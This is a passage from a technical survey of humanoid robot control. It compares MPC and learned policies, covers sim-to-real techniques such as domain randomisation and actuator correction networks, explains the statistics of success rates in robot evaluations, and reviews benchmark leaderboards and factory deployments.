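Suppose a robot slowly raises its straight arm. As the arm passes horizontal, the shoulder motor supplies 32 newton-metres, and when the arm comes back down through the same position, it supplies 28. Friction opposes the motion, adding 2 newton-metres to the motor's load on the way up and removing 2 on the way down, so gravity accounts for 30. Dividing 30 by g gives 3.06 kilogram-metres, which is the arm's mass times the distance from the shoulder to its centre of mass. The test doesn't give the mass and distance separately, but the controller needs only their product to hold the arm still.

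With many such measurements, a computer can fit all the masses and inertias together by least squares. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe this as the traditional method in *Contact-UAN*, but point out that many humanoids have no reliable sensor for the torque a joint actually delivers.

Engineers can do without torque readings by replaying recorded motion. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded commands in a simulator under many settings and kept the settings that best reproduced the recorded motion. They varied the trunk's mass and centre of mass, and the gains at each of the 23 joints of a Unitree G1.

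Parameter identification helped surprisingly little in a test where a second simulator stood in for the real robot. After one second of replay, the average position error was 80.8 millimetres without identification and 77.6 with it, probably partly because the simulators differed in ways that adjusting those parameters couldn't correct. This is less worrying for MPC than it looks, because MPC replans from new measurements many times a second. After a quarter of a second, the error was only about 19 millimetres with or without identification.

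The robot's load changes from job to job much more than its own masses do. Suppose the MPC model is set up for a 10-kilogram box, but the box weighs 15 kilograms. If a 90-kilogram robot holds the box half a metre in front of itself, the true centre of mass is about 2 centimetres further forward than the model's. Software can correct the weight estimate from the joint torques, but only once the robot has lifted the box.

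The contact schedule also has to be right. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, compared an RL policy with Boston Dynamics' whole-body MPC on six motions of a simulated Atlas. The two were about equally accurate at walking, with average joint errors of 0.055 radians for RL and 0.047 for MPC. The MPC failed completely at three of the other motions. One was a dance copied from video, in which the reconstructed feet slid along the floor and gave the MPC the wrong contact times. The comparison shows that a bad schedule can make an MPC fail, but it doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, because both controllers ran in simulation.

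### Practising on many slightly different robots

For a policy trained in a simulator, engineers first make the simulated motors behave as much like the real ones as they can. Gearing is important because a motor's rotor turns many times for each turn of the joint, which multiplies its effective inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. A 20:1 gearbox multiplies it by 400. Sleiman and colleagues calculated this effective inertia, including for knees and ankles driven through linkages, and used it to set the gains at each joint. To match a real joint's delay, engineers can send it a sudden command, time how long it takes to respond, and make the simulated joint wait equally long.

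Some error always remains, so engineers add domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. At the start of each practice run, the computer draws a list of parameters ξ from a distribution P. Training then looks for the network weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E_{ξ ~ P} [ E_{runs with π_θ and ξ} [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] ]

Here E means an average, π_θ is the policy and rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The inner average is over the random events in runs on one simulated robot, and the outer average is over all the simulated robots that P can produce.

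*CrossBFM* (2026), a project on sharing learned behaviour between different humanoids, gives a concrete example of P:

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Mass added to the pelvis | −3 to +3 kg |
| Pelvis centre of mass | Up to 2.5 cm forwards or backwards, 5 cm sideways or vertically |
| Joint gains | 80% to 120% of their normal values |
| Foot friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Error in measured joint angles | Up to 0.01 radians |
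| Motor delay | 0 to 4 simulation steps |
| Pushes, every 1 to 3 seconds | Up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction |

According to the earlier pendulum calculation, the hardest of these pushes would force the robot at the shelf to take a step. A policy trained this way gets a lot of practice at recovering its balance.

Making every range as wide as possible can make the policy perform worse on the real robot, because the policy has to do well on average across P and the real robot is only one point in P. Suppose a policy can't tell how slippery the floor is, and the penalty for falling is far larger than the reward for stopping quickly. It will then learn to brake only as hard as the most slippery training floor allows. On a real floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the policy could use 83% of the grip if the coefficient ranged from 0.5 to 0.7 in training, but only half if it ranged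 from 0.3 to 1.2.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that wide ranges can also slow down training, and that even a wide range doesn't guarantee that the real robot lies inside it. Lee recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as practical, then randomising only what remains uncertain. He also warns against combinations of parameters that no real robot could have, since the policy can learn the wrong lessons from them. This seems like good advice, especially for tasks that need fast and accurate motion.

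A policy that must work in varied conditions loses less performance if it can infer which conditions it is in. For example, a foot slip is evidence that the floor is slippery. But the network must learn to walk and to infer the hidden conditions at the same time, which is harder than learning to walk in known conditions. Many teams therefore train a "teacher" policy that receives the true conditions from the simulator, then train a "student" to copy it using only data that the real robot's sensors can provide.

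Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learn to Teach*, trained the teacher and student together in simulation, so that the student could learn from experience the teacher had already collected. In a later version, the teacher also learns from the student's experience, which exposes it to situations the student gets into because its information is poorer. According to Georgia Tech's *LIDAR Lab-mates Moving Humanoid Robots Closer to Adaptability in the Real World*, this halved the training data and time. A real humanoid walked on more than a dozen kinds of terrain, including sand, gravel, grass and stairs, without depth sensors or retraining. Georgia Tech (2026) also shows the robot crossing a slippery floor that gave it trouble under the manufacturer's controller. The comparison is useful, but it is hard to say how large the improvement was without success rates.

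Randomisation has another limit, which is that it can only vary what the simulator represents. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show this by rewriting the equation of motion. Changing the simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping the normal values and adding a disturbance torque d:

M(q) v̇ + b(q, v) = Sᵀτ + Σ JᵀF + d(s, ξ)

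The disturbance depends on the robot's state s and the parameters ξ. Training covers the real robot only if some choice of ξ produces the real disturbance. If the simulator uses a simple friction formula, no choice of ξ will reproduce gears that stick at certain angles.

Cha and colleagues instead generate d with a small neural network. They give it new random weights at the start of each practice run and cap the torque it can add. The network gives the policy a much greater variety of disturbances to practise against. It isn't meant to imitate the real robot, and it requires no recordings from it. Policies trained this way transferred without further training to TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. They also coped better with rough ground and unfamiliar friction than policies trained with conventional randomisation.

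### Atlas and the fridge

Boston Dynamics' fridge lift shows how far a policy trained in randomised simulation can get. The policy was trained for millions of simulated hours, with rewards for following an animation and holding the fridge steady while simulated forces pushed and pulled on both the robot and the fridge.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose an animation as the reference because it let them use joint movements that a person can't make, such as turning the torso 180 degrees. The simulator varied the fridge's weight, the floor's friction and the strength of the motors.

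The training loads ranged from 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms). On the real robot, the policy moved a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) in total. The engineers had filled it with objects from around the lab, so the weight was uneven and could shift as the robot moved.

When the load is more than 40% above the training maximum, part of the task changes by less than that. Suppose the fridge's centre is 40 centimetres in front of the centre of mass of the 90-kilogram robot. A 70-pound fridge moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 10 centimetres, and a 100-pound one by about 13. The robot therefore has to lean back somewhat further in a way it has already practised. The force needed to hold the fridge up still rises by over 40%, so the motors and grippers must have had strength to spare.

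The robot's design also helped. Both of Atlas's actuator types are rotary, and Rodriguez and colleagues say rotary actuators are much easier to represent well in simulation. The company also credits domain randomisation and its testing process for the small gap between simulation and the real robot, but it published no experiment that separates the effects of these three factors.

The demonstration is strong evidence that the method can produce such a lift. Boston Dynamics says the robot performed the move "very consistently", but it published no failure rate or number of attempts, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how often a lift fails. The team also tests policies on the robot and uses the results to adjust the training, so the finished behaviour doesn't show how often a first version works.

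In *ZEST*, Sleiman and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 to climb onto and off a box without cameras. In training, they varied the robot's starting distance from the box by up to 10 centimetres either way and its direction by up to 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. On the real robot, every trial that started within those limits succeeded, but trials that started outside them succeeded only occasionally.

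The height of the box mattered less. Training covered heights from 70 to 80 centimetres, but the real robot climbed onto a 55-centimetre box and down from a 95-centimetre one. This may be because the robot can feel a different height when it makes contact, but without a camera it can't tell that it is standing in the wrong place. The fridge result fits this explanation, since Atlas can feel extra weight through its joints. Both examples suggest a policy can work outside its training range more easily when its sensors register the change in time to respond.

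### Correcting the simulator with real data

Engineers can also record the real robot and use the recordings to correct the simulator. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey and colleagues did this by training a network to alter the commands that reach the simulated motors. For a robot state s and command a, they looked for the correction μ that minimises

average of ‖ f(s, a) − f_sim(s, a + μ(o)) ‖²

Here f gives the real robot's next state and f_sim gives the simulator's. The input o contains each joint's speed, and the difference between its target and actual angle, over the last 60 milliseconds. If the real knee responds more weakly than the simulated one, the network weakens the simulated knee's command until the two move alike. The simulator still computes the rigid-body motion and the contacts, so the network only has to learn to correct the motor model's errors.

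The team first trained a walking policy with ordinary domain randomisation and recorded 6.5 minutes of it on a real G1, varying the step rate and foot height. To train the correction network, they repeatedly placed a simulated G1 in a recorded state, replayed the next 0.48 seconds of commands, and rewarded the network for matching the recorded joint motion. Once the network was good enough, they froze it and trained new policies in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs only the new policy, because the correction network is needed only to make simulated motors behave like real ones.

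The replay has to start with the right forces under the feet. In the team's simulator, feet press slightly into the floor, and raising the robot by 2 millimetres cuts the force by about half. If the replay started from the wrong height, the correction network would learn to compensate for that error rather than for the motors' behaviour. Fey and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to estimate the foot's height and tilt from the robot's joint sensors and inertial sensor. In a test between two simulators, policies trained with these estimates survived for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs, compared with 49.8% for policies trained with a cruder estimate.

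On the real G1, they compared policies from the corrected simulator with policies from the ordinary one:

| Task | Ordinary simulator | Corrected simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Running at commands of 1 to 2.5 m/s | Similar speed | Similar speed with about 20% less torque |
| Running at a command of 3 m/s | Motors overheated within seconds and protection cut in | Reached 3.13 m/s |
| Pulling down with a set force | Baseline | 43% less error |
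| Jumping, after extra training for height | Failed on landing | Jumped higher and landed stably |

These gains are impressive because the recordings contained only walking. The jumping result also shows how reinforcement learning can make a small modelling error worse. Both policies could copy a normal jump, but when the team rewarded extra height, the one trained in the ordinary simulator probably learned a jump that relied on motor behaviour the real robot didn't have.

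However, the correction wasn't the only difference between the two groups of policies. The ordinary policies also trained with extra randomisation of the robot's own properties, while the corrected ones kept only random ground, friction and pushes. Some of the torque saving may come from dropping the extra randomisation, which can make a policy cautious. The experiment compares two complete training recipes, which is probably the comparison engineers choosing between them care about most, but it doesn't measure the value of the correction network alone. The network also doesn't account for motor temperature, so it may become less accurate as the robot warms up.

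Gao and colleagues had earlier used a similar correction on the G1, recording the robot's position with motion-capture cameras. Retraining with the correction reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres on a kicking motion that was in the recordings, and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a basketball celebration that was not. On the real robot, they compared the retrained policies only with the originals, so these results don't show whether the correction beats more careful identification or randomisation.

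The project also shows how hard real data can be to collect. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips of energetic motion. The motors overheated and two robots broke during recording, so the team settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. *Contact-UAN* avoided much of this difficulty by recording ordinary walking and using one correction network for all motors of the same type.

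*World Translation* (2026) notes that randomisation gives up some performance, while system identification can't capture effects outside the equations engineers have chosen. A learned correction can capture some of those effects, but only if they appear in the recordings. Careful motor models and moderate randomisation may be enough for a walking robot that only needs to stay upright. If the job depends on accurate forces or on running the motors near their limits, a few minutes of real data look well worth collecting.

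### Fitting a video model to one body

A video generator has already learned from real scenes, so it doesn't need a simulator's physics, but it still needs varied recordings of the particular robot, paired with the matching commands. From these it learns what the robot looks like and how it moves in response to each command.

Ye and colleagues tested how much of this knowledge DreamZero could learn from videos of people and of another robot. They chose nine tasks missing from the AgiBot's training data and recorded eight demonstrations of each. In one experiment, people filmed from their own point of view as they performed the tasks, producing 12 minutes of video. In the other, operators performed the tasks with YAM, a different robot with two arms, producing 20 minutes.

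These new recordings contained no actions. The team mixed them equally with the original AgiBot data and continued training, using the new recordings only to improve video prediction. The model still learned from the AgiBot data how pictures relate to that robot's commands.

| Training | Average progress on the nine tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original DreamZero | 38.3% | 7.6 points |
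| With 12 minutes of human video | 54.3% | 10.4 points |
| With 20 minutes of YAM video | 55.4% | 9.5 points |

The relative gains were about 42% and 45%. These are large gains for so little video, and they suggest that a model can learn what a task should look like from one body and carry it out with another. But the errors are also large. If they are independent, the gain from human video is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it. The comparison also lacks a model given the same extra training without the new videos. And although the tasks were new to the AgiBot, the model had already seen demonstrations of all nine, so the results don't measure how well it handles tasks it has never seen.

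In a separate experiment, the team moved DreamZero to the YAM robot itself by training the AgiBot model on 55 YAM recordings, which covered 11 tasks and totaled about 30 minutes. This time the data included actions, because the model had to learn how to move a new pair of arms. The adapted policy followed instructions to pick up and place objects that were absent from the YAM data, including pumpkins, teddy bears and paper bags. Ye and colleagues give examples of this but no success rate.

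Both robots have two arms with simple two-fingered grippers, which probably made the transfer much easier. Neither had to balance on legs. Ye and colleagues expect robots with more joints to need more play data, because more combinations of joint movements can produce similar pictures. They also suggest that humanoids may benefit more from human video because they look and move more like people. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, and these experiments can't settle it.

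### What the pictures leave out

Real video is a very good source of information about appearance, including how a shirt folds when someone lifts its collar, how a cluttered shelf looks from different angles, and what happens when one object blocks another.

Force is harder to get from video. If a person lifts a box of mass m with upward acceleration a, the upward force on the box is m(g + a). A calibrated video can show a but not m, so the force remains unknown. Video can reveal some other physical properties. A box sliding to a stop on a level floor slows at a rate of μg, so a clip of it reveals the friction coefficient μ but not the mass. Most clips of people carrying boxes don't show a box sliding like this.

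Video shows even less about the force in a steady grip. Suppose the robot holds a 10-kilogram box between its palms and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Each palm has to support about 49 newtons of weight, so it must press inwards with at least 98 newtons. For a 2-kilogram box, the robot needs to press with only about 20 newtons with each palm. If the boxes are rigid, the two grips can look identical, and so can a safe grip and one that is about to slip.

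Robot recordings can provide some of the missing information if they include joint torques or touch data, but positions and images alone often don't provide it. A simulator can provide it more directly because engineers can set the mass and friction.

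## Measuring reliability on real robots

Teams usually report a controller's reliability on a real robot as a success rate, the percentage of attempts that succeeded. For tasks that involve handling objects, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number of attempts at 10 to 60, and adds that teams often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

A success rate also leaves out much of what an owner cares about. Two robots might each set the box on the table 95% of the time, but one might fail by putting it down in the wrong place and the other by falling over.

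### Running a fair trial

The team should write down what counts as success before the first run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. For the box job, the team would have to decide whether a run counts if the box lands on its side, or if the robot stumbles and recovers. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that someone other than the writer of the criteria score the runs, because a second person is more likely to notice what the criteria fail to cover.

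Starting conditions can matter more than the choice of policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, with five runs of each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, so the whole difference came from the other two, where the first policy succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the second in 5. If the team had tested one policy mostly from easy arrangements and the other mostly from hard ones, it could have found a large gap favoring either policy.

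They later retested the first policy after someone had reorganised the lab. On four of the original arrangements, it had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the change and failed all 8 afterwards. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. A measured success rate therefore applies to a particular room as well as to a robot, and a buyer should expect to measure it again on site.

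When a team compares two policies, it should mix their runs in random order during one session. Otherwise, changes in sunlight or motor temperature may affect one policy more than the other. The person scoring the runs, and preferably the person putting the box back on the shelf, should not know which policy is running. People who recorded the training demonstrations are a poor choice for either job, since they know which placements suit the robot.

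Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend a checklist of smaller steps. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy completed only 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, but nearly always failed to lift it afterwards. An engineer who saw only the 17% success rate might have discarded a policy that needed work on one step.

### Successes, interventions and falls

The success rate per attempt is useful for comparing policies. The average time between interventions, when a person has to pause, reset or help the robot, determines how many robots one person can look after. Falls per hour matter for safety and repair costs.

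Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds in 95% of them, so it fails three times an hour. If it notices and corrects two of those failures by itself, a person has to step in once an hour. If it also falls once every 600 hours, or once in 36,000 attempts, the falls are too rare to noticeably affect the success rate, but they may be the most important fact about the robot.

These measures can also move in opposite directions. If an operator steps in at the first sign of trouble, the robot may rarely fall or fail the task, but only because the operator is doing part of the work. A run with an intervention should therefore count as a failure of autonomy, even if the box ends up on the table.

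### How many runs a claim needs

If a robot succeeds with probability p, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is pⁿ. A team that has seen n successes and no failures can find the lowest p that would still produce such a streak 5% of the time:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 successes in 30 runs, this gives 9.5%, so at 95% confidence, a robot with a perfect score could still fail almost one time in ten. For large n, the formula is close to 3/n. The same approximation works for time, so a robot that runs for T hours without falling could still have a true rate of up to about 3/T falls per hour.

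| Claim | Test needed, with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At least 90% success | 29 attempts |
| At least 99% success | 299 attempts |
| At least 99.9% success | 2,995 attempts |
| Less than one fall per 100 hours | 300 hours |
| Less than one fall per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |

One failure during the 99.9% test would raise the number of attempts required to about 4,740. The four Kuavo robots that danced in Beijing ran for a total of 16 minutes without a fall. That result alone rules out only rates above about 11 falls per hour.

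Published limits for the same result can differ by convention. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 runs, whereas the formula above gives 86.1%. The survey splits the 5% chance of error between an upper and a lower limit, while the formula assigns all of it to the lower limit.

All these figures assume the runs are independent. The survey points out that runs may share a setup, an operator or a work session, which makes them more alike. Five runs from each of four box positions give less information than 20 runs from 20 positions, especially if the position determines the result, as it mostly did with the shirts.

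Small failure rates also add up over a long job. If each step succeeds 96% of the time and the steps are independent, the robot completes 20 steps with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. To complete all 20 steps 95% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time. A robot that can detect a failed step and repeat it will do better, so a test of a long job should also measure recovery.

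Comparing two policies takes even more runs. In the survey's example, the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 runs could be noise. A team would need about 360 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Teams can reduce the number of runs they need by pairing them. *Mulligan* (2026), a project on collecting robot training data, tested its policies from the same 50 starting states and compared each pair only on the states where their results differed. Suppose a new policy and an old one both succeed from 30 of the states and both fail from 8. Only the new one succeeds from another 10, and only the old one from the remaining 2. Their success rates are 80% and 64%. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10–2 would occur about 4% of the time. Treating the results as two unrelated sets of 50 runs would give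 about 12%, which is much weaker evidence of a difference.

Partial credit can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, describes a difference that took 80 runs to establish with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 with graded scores. The disadvantage is that a robot could earn a high progress score without being useful, for example if it always carries the box to the table and then drops it.

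Some teams check the results after each run and stop as soon as one policy appears to be ahead. This makes them much more likely to mistake luck for a real difference. Sequential tests correct for repeated checking, and *Physical AI* describes one that needed up to 32% fewer runs than comparable methods.

### The best-of-eight test

These calculations change how to interpret 1X's test of its video-generating policy, 1XWM, in which the robot NEO tried to pull a tissue from a box. 1X reports that NEO succeeded 30% of the time when the model generated one video, and 45% when the model generated eight and NEO followed the best one.

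The post doesn't give the number of runs for this test. Its other robot tests used 30 per task, but 30 runs can't produce a 45% success rate, since 13 successes would be 43% and 14 would be 47%. Twenty runs would fit both reported figures, with 6 successes (30%) for one video and 9 (45%) for eight.

If there were 20 runs each, the 95% intervals for the success rates are about 12% to 54% for one video and 23% to 68% for eight. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as the observed one about half the time. With 30 runs each and 9 successes against 14, that would happen about three times in ten. 1X's chart makes the difference look more convincing than it is because its error bars show one standard error, which covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Detecting a true improvement from 30% to 45% with 80% probability would take about 160 runs each.

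The test is weak evidence that choosing among videos helps, although the idea is reasonable. If each video had an independent 30% chance of leading to success, and the selector could always identify a good one, eight videos would give a success rate of 94%, far higher than the actual result. Perhaps many failures come from something all eight videos share, such as a wrong estimate of depth, or perhaps the selector can't detect the flaws that matter.

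### Shared tests of world-action models and VLAs

Most of the results so far come from the policies' own developers. A shared test can be more informative because the same people or software evaluate every developer's policy.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares policies on real robots at seven universities that already had the same equipment, a Franka arm on a movable table. An evaluator arranges a scene and chooses a task, and a server assigns two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs both from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and records which was better.

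The organisers turn these preferences into a ranking with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two policies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a policy that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. The basic model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, so tasks that are too hard or too easy for both policies would distort the ranking. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of the task and for each policy's strength at different kinds of task.

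RoboArena's first study made 612 comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the team also ran every policy on every task, a total of 4,284 episodes. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from those episodes better than the usual centralised test did.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies often didn't finish their assigned evaluations, and the organisers now mark policies with few samples. The review reports that DreamZero and other world-action models ranked near the top, along with a VLA called Spirit, whose position was still uncertain. A high rank doesn't show that a policy is reliable, because a poor policy can rank first if the others are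 worse.

RoboLab-120 is a simulated test that NVIDIA runs, mostly of picking things up and putting them down. Its leaderboard publishes the counts behind each score. These are some of the entries on 5 December 2026:

| Policy | Type | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 2,579 of 3,000 | 86.0% |
| Lakeside | "LWM" | 1,531 of 3,000 | 51.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 590 of 1,200 | 49.2% |
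| Praxis-1 | World-action model | 555 of 1,200 | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World-action model | 515 of 1,200 | 42.9% |
| Cosmic | Task and motion planning with learned models | 508 of 1,200 | 42.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 336 of 1,200 | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World-action model | 308 of 1,200 | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 87 of 1,200 | 7.2% |

The best VLA leads the best world-action model by about 3 points. If the runs are independent, two equally good policies would differ by that much about 15% of the time. Scores vary much more within each group, from 3.4% to 49.2% for VLAs and from 22.9% to 46.2% for world-action models, so knowing a policy's group does little to help predict how well it will do. Both groups are far behind AMP1, in which a language model acts as an agent.

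DreamZero was well ahead of π0.5 in NVIDIA's own tests on real robots, but here the two are too close to rank. The robots, tasks and training data all differ, so this doesn't refute NVIDIA's result, but it suggests that a lead in a developer's own tests may not carry over to someone else's.

The ranking also changes quickly. The leaderboard review describes π0.5 and DreamZero as the top two before NVIDIA added a newer model of its own, and by December they were 15th and 16th of 21. In September, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) announced that the model of the same name had set a record. Five entries have since passed it, one of them a world-action model and the other four of other types. The company also measured how much computing models need, which success rates don't show. On the same processor, Cosmos 3 Nano, another world-action model, needed about 4.7 times as much computing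 per second of motion as π0.5. A version of FLUX 3 Action that removes noise in one step was faster than π0.5 and still scored 38.3%.

RoboDojo, run from the University of Hong Kong, covers 42 simulated two-arm tasks. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports that VPP2, a world-action model from the Chinese company Robotera, succeeded in 32.26% of attempts. Robotera says this is the top score, but another company, Simate, has also claimed first place.

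Robotera also tested VPP2 on a pair of real ALOHA arms, without training it on the specific tasks. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, against 40% for π0.5, and did better on nine of ten kinds of task. If the two policies were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that VPP2 was better in this setup, but Robotera developed VPP2, ran the test and chose the only competitor.

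NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, so the simulated scores are probably useful for choosing between policies. None of these tests uses a real humanoid or measures falls. A policy that does well on a bolted-down arm may do much worse on a humanoid, whose hands move with a body that has to balance.

### MPC against learned control

For some years, engineers have compared MPC with learned control on the same robot. Google's *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) tested both on a robot that had a fraction of a second to see, reach and cradle an object thrown at high speed. One controller was an MPC that optimised the motion subject to constraints. The other was an RL policy, trained by a method that tries out changes to the network without computing derivatives.

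The Google team compared the two on real hardware for how much training data they needed, how well they transferred from simulation, and how they coped with changed conditions, and proposed ways to combine them. The study is a useful model for a fair comparison, but its results are mostly out of date because RL for legged robots has improved a great deal since then. Its robot was also not a humanoid. The more recent comparison by Sleiman and colleagues used a humanoid, Atlas, but only in simulation.

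A model-based system also won HomeRobot, a competition that the leaderboard review's author helped run. A wheeled robot had to find a named object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams entered the simulated part, and the organisers briefly tested three of the entries in a real apartment. The winning system came first in both settings and used a learned network only to recognise objects. Three entries are too few to conclude much about real homes in general, and the contest predates today's world-action models.

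RoboLab offers a newer comparison between Cosmic and FLUX 3 Action, neither of which is an MPC for balance. Cosmic uses explicit planning, helped by learned models, to search for a sequence of steps and motions. It scored within one point of FLUX 3 Action, which is a good result because it has about 350 million parameters and FLUX 3 Action has 7 billion. However, Cosmic also appears to receive depth measurements that FLUX 3 Action doesn't.

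None of these studies compares an MPC with a visual world model on the same humanoid task. A fair comparison would be hard to set up because the two usually work in different layers, but a team could test one layer at a time. For the upper layer, it could keep the balance controller fixed and compare a conventional object detector and planner with a policy that predicts video. For the lower layer, it could send the same hand and foot targets to an MPC and to an RL policy. Either test would be more informative than comparing two complete robots from different companies, provided the team used the same 50 starting positions for both systems and counted drops, interventions and falls separately.

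### Robots at work

Commercial deployments can provide thousands of attempts, which a laboratory rarely can. So far, the companies involved have mostly published totals.

Agility's Digit has one of the longest records. At the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) announced this total in November 2025, about 17 months after the companies signed a commercial agreement. If Digit did all the work in that time, it averaged roughly 270 totes per weekday. One robot moving a tote every minute could move that many in four and a half hours.

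MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) cites 65,000 hours of reported robot operation. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which draws on Agility's stock-market filing, counts three robots at the company's flagship customer and only one deployment that a customer has confirmed. Three robots running day and night since the agreement would have worked slightly less than 65,000 hours, so the reported total probably covers much more than one warehouse. Without a count of interventions or falls for the same hours, neither total measures reliability.

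Digit's controller combines several methods. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* reports that the warehouse robots use Agility's simulator-trained balance network. Agility says it develops new skills with traditional control, human demonstrations, reinforcement learning and simulation.

Figure says its Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, three per cycle, to within 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours of running time. Early in the project, a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot had practised only outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited job during production.

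Figure's targets were a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles, and no interventions during a shift. Figure doesn't say how often the robot met them. The totals work out at 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds, but the robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so this doesn't prove it was slow. A robot could also meet the placement target and still need interventions. A 10-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with 99% success would get about four wrong, and it would have to correct all of them itself to avoid an intervention.

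Figure reports that the forearm was the hardware that failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. Better control software wouldn't have prevented those failures, so a reliability record should separate hardware faults from wrong decisions. Figure doesn't identify the type of controller in its account. The robot's successor at the plant, Figure 03, runs Helix 02, which Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls a "pixels-to-actions VLA". Figure 03 sorts parts and pulls a heavy cart, but Figure describes this as a demonstration and gives no success rate. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka confirms the 30,000 cars and calls the earlier work a pilot.

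The most precise figure comes from Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's vision-language-action (VLA) model, introduced in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. It adds that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line.

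The uncertainty in the success rate depends heavily on the number of trials, which is missing. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%. With 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. What counts as an attempt matters just as much. If an attempt is one bracket, a 96% success rate means the robot would fill about 44% of 20-bracket containers without an error. If an attempt is a whole container, the same rate means the robot places each bracket correctly about 99.8% of the time.

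The result also covers only one task. In DeepMind's other tests, the same model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

Atlas has less of a working record. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) said that it would ship fleets during the year to Google DeepMind and to a Hyundai centre for developing factory applications. In October, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief* (Pearl, 2026) still described industrial work at Hyundai as a plan, and cited a report from May that the company was building only four Atlas robots a month. Neither account gives working hours, parts handled or interventions. The Atlas team now uses RL for the lower layer, so any record from these robots will be evidence about RL and the policy above it, not about MPC.

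| Robot and site | Reported work | Interventions and falls | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO | More than 100,000 totes | Not given | RL for balance; a mixture of methods for skills |
| Figure 02, BMW | More than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | Target of no interventions; result not given | Not stated |
| Figure 03, BMW | Demonstration | Not given | Helix 02, a VLA with a learned balance layer |
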